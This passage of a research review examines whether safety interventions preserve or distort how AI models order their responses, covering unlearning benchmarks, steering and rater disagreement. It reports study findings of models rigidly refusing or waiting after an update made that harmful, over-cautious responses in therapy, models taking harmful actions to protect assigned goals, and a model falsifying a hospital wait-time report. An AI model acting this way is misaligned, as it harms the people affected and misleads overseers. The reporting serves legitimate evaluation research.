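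Ma and colleagues also tried to separate the behaviors by steering. They subtracted from the yielding direction the part along the updating direction, and did the reverse for the updating direction. They counted a setting as selective if yielding did not rise and updating improved both with reference notes and with notes the user presented. On TruthfulQA, the only dataset they tested, 10 of 36 settings were selective with the modified directions, up from 5 with the originals. The best setting for Llama-3.1-8B cut yielding by 9.4 points and raised updating by 4.5 and 1.5 points. However, some of the 36 settings could have passed by chance, and the best result for Gemma-3-4B came from the original directions.

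### When the cautious choice becomes the harmful one

Losing sensitivity to facts can be more dangerous than losing sensitivity to claims. Choi and Kwon (2026), in *When Context Flips, Safety Breaks*, describe a file server on which an unknown program is writing a lot of data. A backup is due then, so the cautious choice is to log the event and wait for a person to review it. Then a monitor shows that the program is encrypting files and has changed more than 4,000 of them in 90 seconds. Waiting is now harmful, and the system should stop the program immediately.

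Their context-flip test uses pairs of scenarios that offer the same actions, but one version adds a short update that changes which action is best. They made pairs from 351 multiple-choice scenarios in PacifAIst, a benchmark in which an AI's own survival, resources or goals can conflict with human interests. For comparison, they used 100 questions from each of two commonsense benchmarks. The main measure, the brittle safety rate, is the share of scenarios a model got right before the update in which it chose the same action afterwards.

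All 12 models had a higher rate on the safety scenarios (32.4% on average) than on the commonsense questions (15.1%). The table shows five of the models.

| Model | Kept the outdated action: safety | Kept the outdated answer: commonsense |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 16.2% | 15.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 17.2% | 8.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 22.8% | 10.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 43.8% | 15.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 77.6% | 21.8% |

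Accuracy on the original scenarios was a poor predictor of whether a model would keep the outdated action after the update. In scenarios about limited resources, Llama-3.1-8B chose correctly 96.0% of the time before the update, then kept the outdated action in 90.0% of those cases. Qwen3-32B started at 93.6%, so an ordinary safety benchmark would have ranked it slightly below Llama, but it kept the outdated action in only 13.7% of cases.

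Choi and Kwon attribute the failures to safety training that teaches fixed rules. This is plausible, but they compared different models rather than testing the same model before and after safety training. The two sets of questions also differ in more than their connection to safety. The commonsense updates may have been more decisive, which would lower every model's failure rate. People who checked a sample of the updates judged 94.3% valid, but a valid update can still be hard to interpret.

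The written explanations are more informative about what went wrong. Choi and Kwon had a language model classify 121 failures from 11 models. Ten of the models mentioned the update every time, so they had not overlooked it. In 76% of the failures, the model said it would refuse that kind of action whatever the situation.

A model can also look insensitive to a relevant detail because it doubts that the detail is true. Claude Sonnet 4.6 treated the update as false or manipulative in 14 of its 21 failures, compared with 2 of 73 failures for nine other models. This may be partly reasonable, since an update is only text in a prompt and attackers use false reports to manipulate models. Choi and Kwon reply that Claude accepted the updates to commonsense questions. But believing a false update to those questions does no harm, while believing a false report that seems to justify secret action could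 do great harm, so it makes sense to demand better evidence for the report.

Safety filters can miss relevant details too. Choi and Kwon wrote 24 scenarios in which an AI agent's usual cautious action becomes harmful, including the one with the file server. Three filters given only the proposed action caught none of the 24. One of them, a language model applying a fixed policy, also blocked 6 of the 24 correct interventions. A language model also given the system's current state caught all 24 harmful choices and blocked no correct ones. "Log and wait" reads the same whether the program is making a backup or destroying files, so a filter given only the action can't rank the two cases correctly.

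### Moral dilemmas and the effect of context

Sauter and Schirmer started from 302 dilemmas in which one of the two possible actions breaks a moral rule, such as the rule against breaking the law. They then added one of three kinds of detail. A consequentialist change spells out the benefits of breaking the rule. An emotional change describes the suffering that breaking it would relieve. A relational change replaces a stranger with someone close, such as a family member.

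In nearly all of the 22 models tested, the added details made the rule-breaking action more likely, usually by 5 to 15 percentage points. The newer OpenAI and Anthropic models shifted less than the older ones. Stricter safety training could explain that difference, but this is again a comparison between different models.

A survey of 132 people, covering 20 of the dilemmas, shows why the average shift isn't enough. People responded most to relationships and least to consequences, while most models responded most to consequences. Sauter and Schirmer also used rank correlations to test whether the dilemmas that moved people most also moved each model most. The correlation for GPT-5.1 was between 0.03 and 0.11, depending on the kind of detail. OpenHermes-2.5-Mistral-7B reached 0.52 for consequences and 0.61 for emotion, although it agreed with people on only 35% of the original dilemmas. These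 correlations are imprecise with only 20 dilemmas, but they measure whether details affect models and people in similar ways, which agreement on the original dilemmas doesn't show.

The steering experiment compared one model, Llama-3.1-8B, before and after an intervention. Sauter and Schirmer computed a vector for each kind of detail by subtracting the activations for the original dilemmas from those for the changed ones. On 32 new dilemmas, adding the vector increased the measured effect of the detail, and subtracting it reduced the effect to zero and below. Steering lowered scores by 1 to 3 points on benchmarks of general knowledge, commonsense reasoning and ethics.

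However, the measured effect compares the steered response to the changed dilemma with the unsteered response to the original. A deployed model would normally use the same steering for both. In a separate control, Sauter and Schirmer steered the original dilemmas and found that the responses moved by nearly as much as they did for the changed dilemmas. Their fitted lines give an estimate of the gap between the two versions when both are steered at the strongest negative setting. The table gives gaps in the probability of choosing the rule-breaking action, in percentage points.

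| Added detail | Gap without steering | Gap with only the changed version steered | Gap with both versions steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consequences | 8.9 | −2.1 | 11.0 |
| Emotion | 2.4 | −10.6 | 4.5 |
| Relationship | 5.8 | −2.7 | 7.8 |

With both versions steered, the model would still respond to the details about as much as before. The vector seems to raise the model's threshold for breaking rules in general. A developer who wanted the model to ignore family ties would need a reliable way to find the prompts that mention them, and would have to steer only those.

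### Therapy sessions at four levels of severity

A test that grades cases by severity can show whether a model's response changes when it should. In *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful*, Suhas, Sherrill and colleagues (2026) tested four models on prolonged exposure therapy, a treatment for post-traumatic stress disorder in which the patient recounts a traumatic memory in detail and stays with the distress it causes. A therapist who steps in to calm the patient can undermine the treatment, because the patient needs to learn that the distress is bearable.

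The researchers used 250 moments from simulated sessions. A language model had sorted these moments into routine cases, distress, near-crisis and imminent risk. A panel of three other language models judged every response alongside a reference response from a baseline system trained on the treatment protocol.

The table shows the average score for therapeutic appropriateness, where 1 is best.

| Model | Routine (12 cases) | Distress (57) | Near-crisis (175) | Imminent risk (6) |
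|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.33 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.48 | 0.22 |

Scores for acknowledging the patient's distress stayed close to 1 for every model except GPT-OSS-20B, so a test of warmth would not have detected the decline. The most common fault was interrupting the memory with calming exercises. Between 34% and 42% of the responses from Sonnet, Qwen and Gemini included the reassurance "you are safe", which is kind in most conversations but works against this treatment. Gemini sometimes treated a memory as a current emergency. When a patient recalled being held hostage, it advised following instructions from the authorities at the scene. This advice did not reflect the relevant detail that the patient was describing the past in a therapy session.

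The sharp drop at the highest level is much less certain than the pattern as a whole. It rests on six cases, or 18 judgments per model. The judges also disagreed about appropriateness, with Claude Opus 4.6 averaging 0.52 and GPT-5.4 averaging 0.90. Some of the severity labels are doubtful too, since the remembered hostage situation counted as an imminent risk. And a therapist should stop the exercise if a patient really is in immediate danger, so departing from the treatment plan isn't always a mistake.

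Suhas and colleagues blame safety training, but all four models had already been through it, and the study did not compare them with versions from before that training. The same limit applies to their second test, which used exercises from cognitive behavioral therapy, in which patients learn to question distorted thoughts. When the researchers made some of the exercises more severe, one model's task completion rate fell from 92% to 71%. The model did respond to severity, but testing whether safety training caused this response would require giving the same exercises to a version from before that training.

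## Unlearning and the knowledge next to what is removed

Unlearning can also make a model respond to the wrong detail. After a developer removes a model's knowledge of the Challenger disaster, the model may fail on questions about the Challenger Deep, the deepest known point in the ocean, because they also contain the word "Challenger". This resembles over-refusal, although the model often gives a wrong or garbled answer instead of declining. Unlearning complicates a test of ordering because a successful removal must change part of the order.

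### The ideal result

Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, defend the classical definition of unlearning. A developer has trained a model on a dataset and wants to remove the influence of the forget set, a precisely specified part of that data. The rest of the data is the retain set. Ideally, nobody could tell the result apart from the retrained model, which learns from scratch on the retain set alone. Training involves random choices, so the definition compares the range of models that each procedure could produce:

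distance(models after unlearning, retrained models) ≤ tolerance.

*Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth* (2025) sets the same goal for every input, including inputs unrelated to the forget set.

*Unlearning in LLMs* calls retraining a large language model just to check unlearning computationally infeasible in most cases. The TOFU and MUSE benchmarks avoid this problem by fine-tuning a model on new material, such as facts about invented authors, and then unlearning part of it. Producing the retrained model then only requires repeating the fine-tuning without the forget set. RWKU, which covers famous people, and WMDP, which covers hazardous knowledge, have no retrained model for comparison. Yoon and colleagues would say these two benchmarks test suppression, since a model could pass by refusing every question on the topic.

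### The part of the ordering that can stay

For knowledge, a natural case score is the probability that the model answers a question correctly. Suppose a tester has 100 questions, and the ten that the model answers most reliably are about the topic to remove. After perfect unlearning, those ten should rank below the other 90 instead of above them. This reverses 900 of the 4,950 pairs, so Kendall's tau can't exceed 0.64, and a tester who expected a value near 1 would reject perfect unlearning.

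A fairer test leaves those ten questions out of the ranking and checks separately that their scores fell far enough. The other 90 should keep their order and the gaps between their scores.

Betello, Purificato and colleagues (2026), in *SURF*, prove when this must happen for one kind of recommender system, which ranks items such as films for each user. Their method trains a small second model on data related to the item to remove, multiplies that model's scores by a strength α, and subtracts them from the original scores. Two remaining items are certain to keep their order if

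original gap between them > 2 × α × (largest score from the second model, ignoring signs).

If α is 1 and the largest score is 0.5, any two items more than 1 apart keep their order. Closer items may change places. Most unlearning methods for language models change the weights instead of subtracting scores, so this guarantee doesn't apply to them.

### Masking the removed answer

The same problem arises within a single case, because the probabilities of the possible answers must sum to 1. Suppose an image classifier gives a photo probabilities of 0.60 for "cat", 0.20 for "dog", 0.15 for "fox" and 0.05 for "rabbit", and a developer wants it to forget cats. A tester can build a reference for redistributing the 0.60 by masking "cat" and dividing the other probabilities by their total, 0.40. This gives 0.50 for "dog", 0.375 for "fox" and 0.125 for "rabbit". The order is the same as before, and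 "dog" is still a third more likely than "fox".

| Answer | Original | Masked reference | Flattened | Swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.60 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Dog | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.375 |
| Fox | 0.15 | 0.375 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Rabbit | 0.05 | 0.125 | 0.32 | 0.125 |

The last two columns show unlearned models that have forgotten cats completely but damaged the remaining answers.

Ha, Park and Yoon (2026), in *Unlearning's Blind Spots*, use this reference to measure over-unlearning, which is damage to retained knowledge near the forget set. They take images from the removed class and alter each one slightly to push it towards the boundary with another class. Their measure is

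OU@ε = average of D(masked original, unlearned model),

where ε is the largest alteration allowed to a pixel and D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. The calculation needs no retained images.

The main experiments removed one of the ten classes in CIFAR-10, a set of small photos, from a classifier called ResNet-18. The table shows some of the results, and its last column covers the 2% of retained test images that most resembled the removed class to the original model.

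| Model | Over-unlearning | Accuracy, all retained classes | Accuracy, closest 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | 94.0% | 57.8% |
| Retrained | 0.238 | 94.7% | 81.1% |
| NegGrad | 0.327 | 81.4% | 37.8% |
| Learn to Unlearn | 0.339 | 89.4% | 53.9% |
| DELETE | 0.122 | 94.0% | 74.4% |
| Spotter | 0.023 | 94.0% | 77.2% |

Spotter is Ha and colleagues' own method. It trains the classifier to match the masked probabilities, so its low score partly reflects training on nearly the same quantity that the test measures. The nine earlier methods they tested scored between 0.096 and 0.339.

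A low score doesn't guarantee that the order survived. In the cat example, the swapped model would score 0.009 and the flattened one 0.03, although only the swapped model changed the order. The score also rises if any probability remains on the removed class, so the original classifier would score 0.27 on the example photo even though it keeps the other three answers in their original proportions. A tester who wants to know only about the ordering should mask the removed class in both models.

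These results apply to classifiers that choose from a fixed list of classes. Ha and colleagues also tested transformers and CLIP, a model that matches images to text, but only as image classifiers. A language model writing freely has no single "Challenger disaster" option to mask. It can state the fact in many ways, and it needs many of the same words for other subjects.

### Harmless questions near a forgotten topic

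Tests on language models therefore usually ask harmless questions close to the forgotten material. For *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms*, Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya (2026) had a language model write 100 safe but expert-level questions in each of two fields, biology and cybersecurity, to match the subjects of WMDP's hazardous questions. They applied RMU, a method that pushes the model's activations for hazardous text in a random direction, to the biology knowledge of Zephyr-7B. Accuracy fell only from 58.7% to 57.6% on MMLU, a general knowledge test, and from 72.0% to 69.2% even on MMLU's school and college biology questions. But on the safe questions close to the hazardous ones, it fell from 98% to 47%.

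An expert checked the cybersecurity questions but not the biology ones, so some of those may be flawed. That probably doesn't explain the fall, because the same model answered nearly all of the biology questions as expected before unlearning.

In *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested several kinds of closeness separately. For the Challenger disaster, they chose 25 facts to remove and wrote retain questions at 16 distances from the topic. The closest questions are about the shuttle itself, such as the year of its first flight. Others share only a word with the topic, such as one about the depth of the Challenger Deep and one about the first letter to appear twice in "Challenger".

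The table shows accuracy for Llama-3.2-3B after each of six unlearning methods. The training data for these runs included questions on related topics, but none from the closest group and none that shared only a word.

| Model | General knowledge | Shares a word | The shuttle itself | Related topics | More distant topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 86% | 70% | 44% | 36% | 48% |
| GradDiff | 64% | 42% | 0% | 14% | 19% |
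| JensUn | 88% | 64% | 0% | 36% | 43% |
| NPO | 85% | 58% | 16% | 21% | 38% |
| PDU | 87% | 64% | 12% | 24% | 34% |
| RMU | 84% | 56% | 0% | 38% | 45% |
| JensUn++ | 87% | 70% | 0% | 32% | 43% |

General knowledge was nearly unchanged with every method except GradDiff, while knowledge of the shuttle disappeared or nearly did. The order also changed, because the original model scored higher on the shuttle than on related topics and all six unlearned models scored lower on it than on those topics. The shuttle scores are all multiples of 4%, which suggests only about 25 questions, but a fall this large under every method is hard to explain by chance.

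Five of the six methods also lowered accuracy on questions that shared only a word with the removed material. With RMU, accuracy fell whenever "Challenger" was capitalized but never when it was in lower case.

Adding other examples of these nearby questions to the training data repaired much of the damage. When Peleg and colleagues did this, average accuracy on all retain questions rose from 23.8% to 45.2% with GradDiff and from 47.1% to 50.5% with JensUn++, their own method, compared with 51.1% for the original model. NPO did not improve on the retain questions, and after RMU the model still revealed every fact under at least one phrasing. The closest questions remained the hardest to protect. After the researchers removed four topics in sequence using the fuller data, average accuracy on those questions fell from 44.0% to 38.7% with JensUn++ and to 17.3% with GradDiff.

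### Questions that mix the two

A real prompt can also contain both forgotten and retained material. Hu, Kale and colleagues (2025) built BLUR, a benchmark that combines a question about each in one prompt. One example pairs a question about what Harry Potter sees in the Mirror of Erised with a question about the name of a kingdom in another series of novels. A model that has unlearned Harry Potter should still be able to name the kingdom.

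They compared the unlearned model's responses with the answer the original model gave when asked only the retain question. The measure was ROUGE-L recall, the share of the original answer's words that also appear, in the same order, in the new response. Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training to make the forget set less likely. The table shows how recall changed for this method when the prompt also contained a forgotten question.

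| Forgotten material | Retain question alone | Both questions |
|---|---|---|
| Harry Potter | 0.31 | 0.14 |
| Hazardous knowledge (WMDP) | 0.23 | 0.06 |
| Famous people (RWKU) | 0.25 | 0.09 |

Recall fell by at least half for all five methods on all three datasets. The drop probably overstates the damage from unlearning, because the original model's recall would have fallen too on the combined prompts. Hu and colleagues don't report that recall, but in one of their examples the original model states Euler's theorem quite differently when the prompt also contains a biology question.

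Another BLUR test, which has a clearer baseline, replaces one wrong option in multiple-choice questions from MMLU with a term from the forgotten material. A question about abstract algebra, for example, might offer "Mpro", a viral enzyme, in place of a number. This should make the question easier, if anything. The substitution slightly raised accuracy for the model unlearned with gradient ascent, from 57.8% to 58.5%, but lowered it for the RMU model from 61.0% to 49.7%. The RMU model was therefore reacting to a word irrelevant to the answer, much as it did to the capitalized "Challenger".

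### Damage at a distance

Su, Shah and Le (2026), in *PREUNLEARN*, measured how far the damage from unlearning spreads. They sorted Wikipedia passages into ten topics and made 100 forget sets of 50 passages each. They used three methods to make two models unlearn each set separately, and measured how much the model's perplexity rose on the forgotten passages, on other passages on the same topic, and on passages on different topics.

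With gradient ascent on Llama-3.1-8B, perplexity rose by average factors of 5.20, 3.80 and 2.42, respectively. The average damage fell with distance in every combination of model and method, although the other two methods had much smaller effects. Unequal damage like this can change an ordering. At the average rates for gradient ascent, the perplexity of a same-topic passage would rise from 10 to 38, overtaking that of an unrelated passage, which would rise from 15 to about 36.

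Perplexity exaggerates the loss of usable knowledge. On multiple-choice questions about the same three groups of passages, accuracy fell by 9.3, 3.6 and 2.9 percentage points. The model still answered 52.1% of the questions about the forgotten passages correctly, down from 61.4%.

Su and colleagues then tried to predict the damage before any unlearning. For a forget set f and another set of passages e, they predicted

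damage ratio = log(rise in perplexity on e) / log(rise in perplexity on f).

A ratio of 0 means that unlearning did no damage to e, and a ratio of 1 means that it damaged e as much as the forget set. The predictor used only features of the two texts, such as their length, variety of words and similarity in meaning. The most informative feature was the distance between the sets' average embeddings (lists of numbers that represent meaning). On topics left out of its training, the best version explained between 53% and 87% of the variation, depending on the model and unlearning method.

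How well it ranks the risks is less clear. The paper's text reports rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.90 for one method, UNDIAL, across both models, but a table gives 0.59 for UNDIAL on Llama under what it describes as the same test. Even a ranking with the lower correlation would help a developer decide which neighboring topics to check first.

*What Should LLMs Forget* (2026) also found more damage to retained examples closer to the forget set in the model's internal representation, and it gives those examples more weight during training. But distance can't identify every loss. *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs* (2025) trains a second model to search for prompts that the unlearned model answers badly, because some gaps lie outside the topics a tester would think to check.

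### The original model or the retrained one

A tester can compare the remaining knowledge with either the original model or the retrained one. The original is always available, but some of its other abilities may depend on the forget set. Yoon and colleagues give the example of a model trained on mathematical reasoning data that the developer had no right to use. If that data made the model better at mathematics in general, a model retrained without it would lack some of that ability. An unlearned model that kept its original ranking of mathematics questions would be evidence that the data still influenced it.

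The references can also rank the labels differently for a single case, and then an unlearned model can't match both. In the cat example, the masked original gives "dog" 0.50 and "fox" 0.375. A classifier trained without cats might associate pointed ears with foxes and give "fox" 0.60 and "dog" 0.30.

In Ha and colleagues' experiment, the retrained classifier had an over-unlearning score of 0.238, worse than seven of the nine earlier methods, yet it was the most accurate on the retained images closest to the removed class. They don't use the retrained model as their standard, because they want to stop a classifier from recognizing a class while preserving the rest of what the original knew. The two standards may differ less in practice than the scores suggest. Spotter, which imitates the masked original, was 77.2% accurate on those images, close to the retrained model's 81.1%. Both did much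 better than the unmasked original, probably because the original had mistaken many of the images for the removed class.

On the forgotten topic, neither reference necessarily shows the behavior a developer wants. Hu and colleagues point out that a retrained language model might invent an answer. A model that said "I don't know" would then fail to match the retrained model.

Scores from the retrained model also vary between training runs. Yang and Yeung (2026), in *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, taught made-up facts to nine small language models and built matching references by repeating the training without the facts to be forgotten. When they retrained a reference, the scores for one fact in ten moved by 0.93 nats or more (a nat is a unit of log-probability, and 0.93 nats is a factor of about 2.5 in probability). Two facts whose scores differ by less than that could easily swap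 ranks from one retrained model to the next.

An unlearned model can also match the retrained model on the phrasings used in training without having forgotten the facts. On new phrasings, some models that had looked adequate still favored the facts they were meant to forget by an average of 2.82 nats (a factor of about 17) more than expected if they had never learned them.

The right reference therefore depends on why the developer is removing something. If the law requires a developer to delete particular records, the right reference is a model retrained without them, even if the developer can only approximate it. Developers removing hazardous knowledge often have no exact list of training documents to leave out, so the practical reference is the original model, with the hazardous questions excluded from the comparison.

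When both the original model and a retrained model are available for comparison, a result worse than both is the clearest sign of damage. On the images closest to the removed class, NegGrad's accuracy was 37.8%, compared with 57.8% for the original model and 81.1% for the retrained one. DELETE scored 74.4%, which was better than the original but worse than the retrained model, and four other earlier methods also fell between the two. For these five of the nine methods, the tester's choice of reference model would decide whether the method counted as helping or harming the knowledge next to what it removed.

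## When the ordering ought to change

Unlearning and some other interventions have to change part of a model's ordering. The most serious objection to the criterion is that the original ordering may be wrong, in which case preserving it preserves a mistake. *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) examines models whose refusals depend on which demographic group a harmful request targets. Fixing this bias will change the order of many requests, so a test that counted every change as damage would favor the biased model.

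Reordering can also come with better judgment, as it probably did when Dong and colleagues gave four models supervised training. To tell whether an intervention improved or damaged the ordering, a tester needs a reference that shows which order is right.

### Three possible references

The unmodified model is the easiest reference to use. It gives a score for any case a tester can write, in the same format as the changed model, and the tester can measure its noise floor. But a comparison with it only shows that the ordering changed, not whether the change was an improvement. (A developer who must delete particular records may need a retrained model as the reference instead.)

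Human judgments can show that the original model was wrong, but people often disagree about harm. For *PowerBench* (2026), a benchmark of requests that would shift power, three annotators labeled 60 responses. All three agreed on whether a response was a refusal in 72% of cases, but they agreed less about harmfulness. No automatic judge matched their harmfulness labels well enough to be useful, so the benchmark reports only refusals. Agreement was also low in *Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups* (2024), where people rating the harm in images had an average inter-rater reliability of 0.25, where 1 is perfect agreement.

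Averaging many ratings reduces random disagreement but can hide consistent differences between groups. In *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters*, Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues (2025) studied ratings of AI-generated images on a scale from 0 to 4. They checked whether images were more likely to count as unsafe, by a reference standard, with each step up a group's scale. The scores of Latinx and East Asian groups followed severity least closely when the reference was trained raters' guidelines, but the scores of Black groups did when it was the rest of the crowd. The choice of reference therefore partly determines whose ordering looks wrong.

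The Latinx and East Asian groups still separated safe images from unsafe ones about as well as other groups did, so they differed from the guidelines mainly on finer distinctions in severity. That suggests giving more weight to pairs that are far apart in severity. This would be only a partial solution, because the Black groups differed from the crowd on broad distinctions too.

People can read, criticize and change a written policy before anyone tests a model, and they can use it to overrule a biased model or crowd. But policies usually define what is allowed and seldom rank violations. Their wording is also open to interpretation. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025), three AI models judged 5,000 responses against OpenAI's published rules for model behavior. Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48.1% of the responses as problematic, while o3 and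 Gemini 2.5 Pro each flagged about 36%. Pairs of judges agreed on only 68% to 77% of the responses. The researchers checked examples and attributed most disagreements to different readings of the rules rather than to carelessness.

A clear rule can also be wrong for a particular case. *Principled Under Pressure* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) includes scenarios in which following an approval rule would harm someone who wasn't present. When OLMo-3 and GPT-OSS-20B reasoned about the stakes before acting, they became more likely to follow the rule. A tester who used the rule as the reference would have counted this as an improvement.

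The three references have different faults, so the safest pairs to test are those that have the same order in all three. If an intervention reverses one of these pairs, the developer has little reason to call the reversal a repair.

### When ratings and actions disagree

A model can also have more than one ordering. It may rate one action as worse than another and still take the worse one more often. *ManagerBench* tested this by giving each model a goal and two options, one of which achieved the goal by harming people. In one scenario, an AI that manages a farm can meet its targets with a plan that injures some workers. In a control set, the harm fell on cheap, replaceable objects such as furniture instead of people, so the sensible choice was to achieve the goal.

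The researchers separately asked the models, and 25 people, which option was more harmful. On their scale, 1 means the option that achieves the goal is much more harmful, and 4 is neutral. People rated the human-harm scenarios 2.14 on average. The table shows results for six of the eight model configurations, all from 2025 or earlier.

| Model | Harm rating (1 is most harmful) | Avoided harming people | Achieved the goal when only objects were at risk |
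|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1.07 | 6.9% | 98.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.46 | 56.0% | 84.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 1.52 | 20.5% | 97.4% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 1.83 | 87.5% | 44.1% |
| GPT-4o | 2.49 | 44.1% | 97.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.99 | 95.9% | 12.9% |

Qwen3-8B rated the harmful options as the worst and chose them the most. Sonnet 4 gave the mildest ratings and avoided harm the most, but it also gave up its goal 87% of the time to protect furniture. Across the eight configurations, the rank correlation between milder ratings and safer choices was 0.55. Eight is too few to establish a trend, but a developer couldn't have used the ratings to predict which models would act safely.

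The study concludes that the models recognize harm but give it too little priority. Its averages show that the models can distinguish scenarios that harm people from those that harm objects. But the averages don't show that a model ranks individual scenarios as people do, so its ratings could still put many scenarios in the wrong order.

Jaipersaud and Creager (2026), in *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, compared ratings with choices case by case. They had Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct compare 14 goals by importance and 18 harms by severity, which gave each one a score. They then combined these into 252 conflicts in which the model had to do the harm or lose the goal, and predicted its choices with

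log-odds of choosing harm ≈ constant + a × importance of goal − b × severity of harm.

The formula explained 56% of the variation in conflicts left out of the fitting. When the researchers instead estimated a separate effect for each goal and harm from the choices, the figure rose to 81%. So this model's ratings help to order its choices, but some goals and harms counted for more or less than the ratings implied.

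A mismatch can also appear within a single scenario. In one scenario from Reblitz-Richardson, a hospital worker named Dana will lose her job unless the average emergency-room wait is below 30 minutes. The true figure is 38. OLMo-3-7B judged that Dana should report it honestly, but when it played Dana, it entered 29 minutes in 20 of 32 runs. Across the scenarios that passed screening, it acted against its own judgment about one time in five. The model could reason before judging but had to choose its action by giving a single letter, which probably accounts for some of the gap. But it acted against its judgment less often when the researcher removed the pressure from the scenarios, so the answer format doesn't explain the whole gap.

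Post-training affects the gap between a model's ratings and its actions. Of two models built on the same Llama-3.1 weights, Meta's version acted against its own ratings, while the Tulu 3 version showed no detectable gap. An intervention could therefore change how a model orders its actions without changing its ratings.

Measurements inside models support this. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* found separate directions in the activations for harmfulness and refusal. Steering along the refusal direction tended to produce refusals without changing the model's judgment of whether a request was harmful. Fine-tuning models to accept harmful requests also had little effect on their internal estimates of harm.

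Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, removed the refusal direction from OLMo-3. The model's refusal rate fell from 25% to zero, while its accuracy on moral judgments hardly changed (73% and 75%). A model that no longer refused anything would therefore have passed a test based on those judgments. In Llama-3.1-8B, however, removing the refusal direction also lowered accuracy on moral judgments, from 75% to 60%.

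The ordering of a model's actions should count when deciding whether an intervention is acceptable, because actions are what affect people. Ratings are more useful for finding the cause of a problem. If a model rates a pair correctly but its actions put the pair in the wrong order, teaching it more about harm probably won't help much.

The tester should also measure actions in the format that the deployed model will use. In Jaipersaud and Creager's one-turn scenarios, Qwen chose the harmful action 48% of the time when it described its next step in a sentence, but 74% when it had to call a software tool. The format matters for stated preferences too. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) compared how models ranked 16 values in the abstract with the ranking implied by their choices in dilemmas. For Llama-3.1-405B, the rank correlation was about 0.2 when the abstract questions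 forced a choice between two values, often where the model had no real preference, and about 0.7 when the model could also answer that they were equal or that it depended.

### Is the original ordering stable enough to preserve?

If a model's ordering changes with every small change in the prompt, there may be little to preserve. *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues, 2026) gave models from five families choices between two options, such as which of two groups of people to save. It repeated each choice with a short cue favoring one option, such as "I personally would prefer to save" followed by the name of a group, and again with a matching cue favoring the other.

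| Test | Average shift from a cue | Average shift from a plain re-run |
|---|---|---|
| Saving one of two groups | 15.0 points | 1.1 points |
| BBQ (social stereotypes) | 17.7 points | 1.7 points |
| DailyDilemmas (everyday moral choices) | 12.3 points | 2.5 points |

In the most extreme example, DeepSeek chose one age group 47% of the time without a cue. Adding a sentence about what a "helpful and thoughtful" assistant would do changed this to 2% or 95%, depending on which group the sentence favored. A tester who measures the noise floor by running identical prompts twice will therefore underestimate how much a model's scores vary in ordinary use.

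These shifts don't show that cases change rank, because a cue could move every case by a similar amount. But some results make a uniform shift unlikely. When GPT-5.2 ran without reasoning, 73% of its significant shifts on BBQ went against the cue and the rest went with it. That figure combines seven kinds of cue, so it is only indirect evidence about the ordering.

Jaipersaud and Creager measured the ordering more directly. They embedded 94 of their conflicts, each originally a few lines long, in fictional scenarios. The added context lowered the log-odds of choosing harm by about 7.5, but it did not compress the differences between scores, since the fitted line had a slope of 1.10. The rank correlation between the two versions was 0.69. If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, about one pair of conflicts in four switched order.

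A change of setting can reverse a quarter of the pairs, so it would be unreasonable to require an intervention to preserve all of them. Parts of the original ordering may also mean very little, since many models barely respond to the size of the evidence. But most pairs kept their order with the added context, and those are worth preserving. A tester can identify them by scoring the original model in several settings.

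Relevant details should change a model's answers, so instability is not always a fault. Blandfort and colleagues found that models tended to associate negative traits with poor people, but cues could push them away from this stereotype more easily than towards it. An intervention that made the models respond equally to both kinds of cue could well be worse, even though the results would look neater.

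### Limits, costs and training to the test

An ordering does not measure how cautious a model is overall. If an intervention subtracted 4 from the log-odds of refusing each of the six requests in the running example, their order and spread would stay the same, but the model would refuse to explain how to build a bomb only 14% of the time. Several real models in *ManagerBench* also combined low caution with a partly sensible order. This rules out using the ordering alone, but not using it together with the target rate and fixed limits, such as a minimum refusal rate for requests about weapons.

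Sampling is a more practical problem, but the number of samples needed depends mostly on the size of the gap. Detecting the flattened model's gaps of 0.01 would take roughly 19,000 samples of each request, whereas by the same standard about 14 are enough to distinguish refusal rates of 0.10 and 0.40. Testing only pairs that start far apart therefore avoids most of the sampling.

Cases that nearly always get the same response still take many samples to rank. In *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, Gondil (2026) sent four models 300 requests at five levels of harm. The models refused 0.3% of the borderline requests at level 3 and 57% of the "likely harmful" requests at level 4. If they refused requests at the two milder levels as rarely as those at level 3, 200 of the 300 requests would be practically tied, and 44% of all pairs would be near-ties.

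Gondil also found almost no requests with refusal rates between 40% and 60%, mostly because each request had three wordings, which normally limited its refusal rate to 0, 33%, 67% or 100%. The gap is therefore little evidence that a tester would have few requests to rank in the middle.

Orderings are even harder to measure in agents. In Jaipersaud and Creager's most realistic setting, where the model had to find the relevant facts in a mailbox, only 2.8% of 1,880 runs ended in the harmful action. That is about 53 runs across 94 conflicts, so at least 40 conflicts must have tied at zero. In 84% of runs, the model neither took the harmful action nor refused to. A tester would have to score these conflicts in a simpler setting and accept that the ordering might differ.

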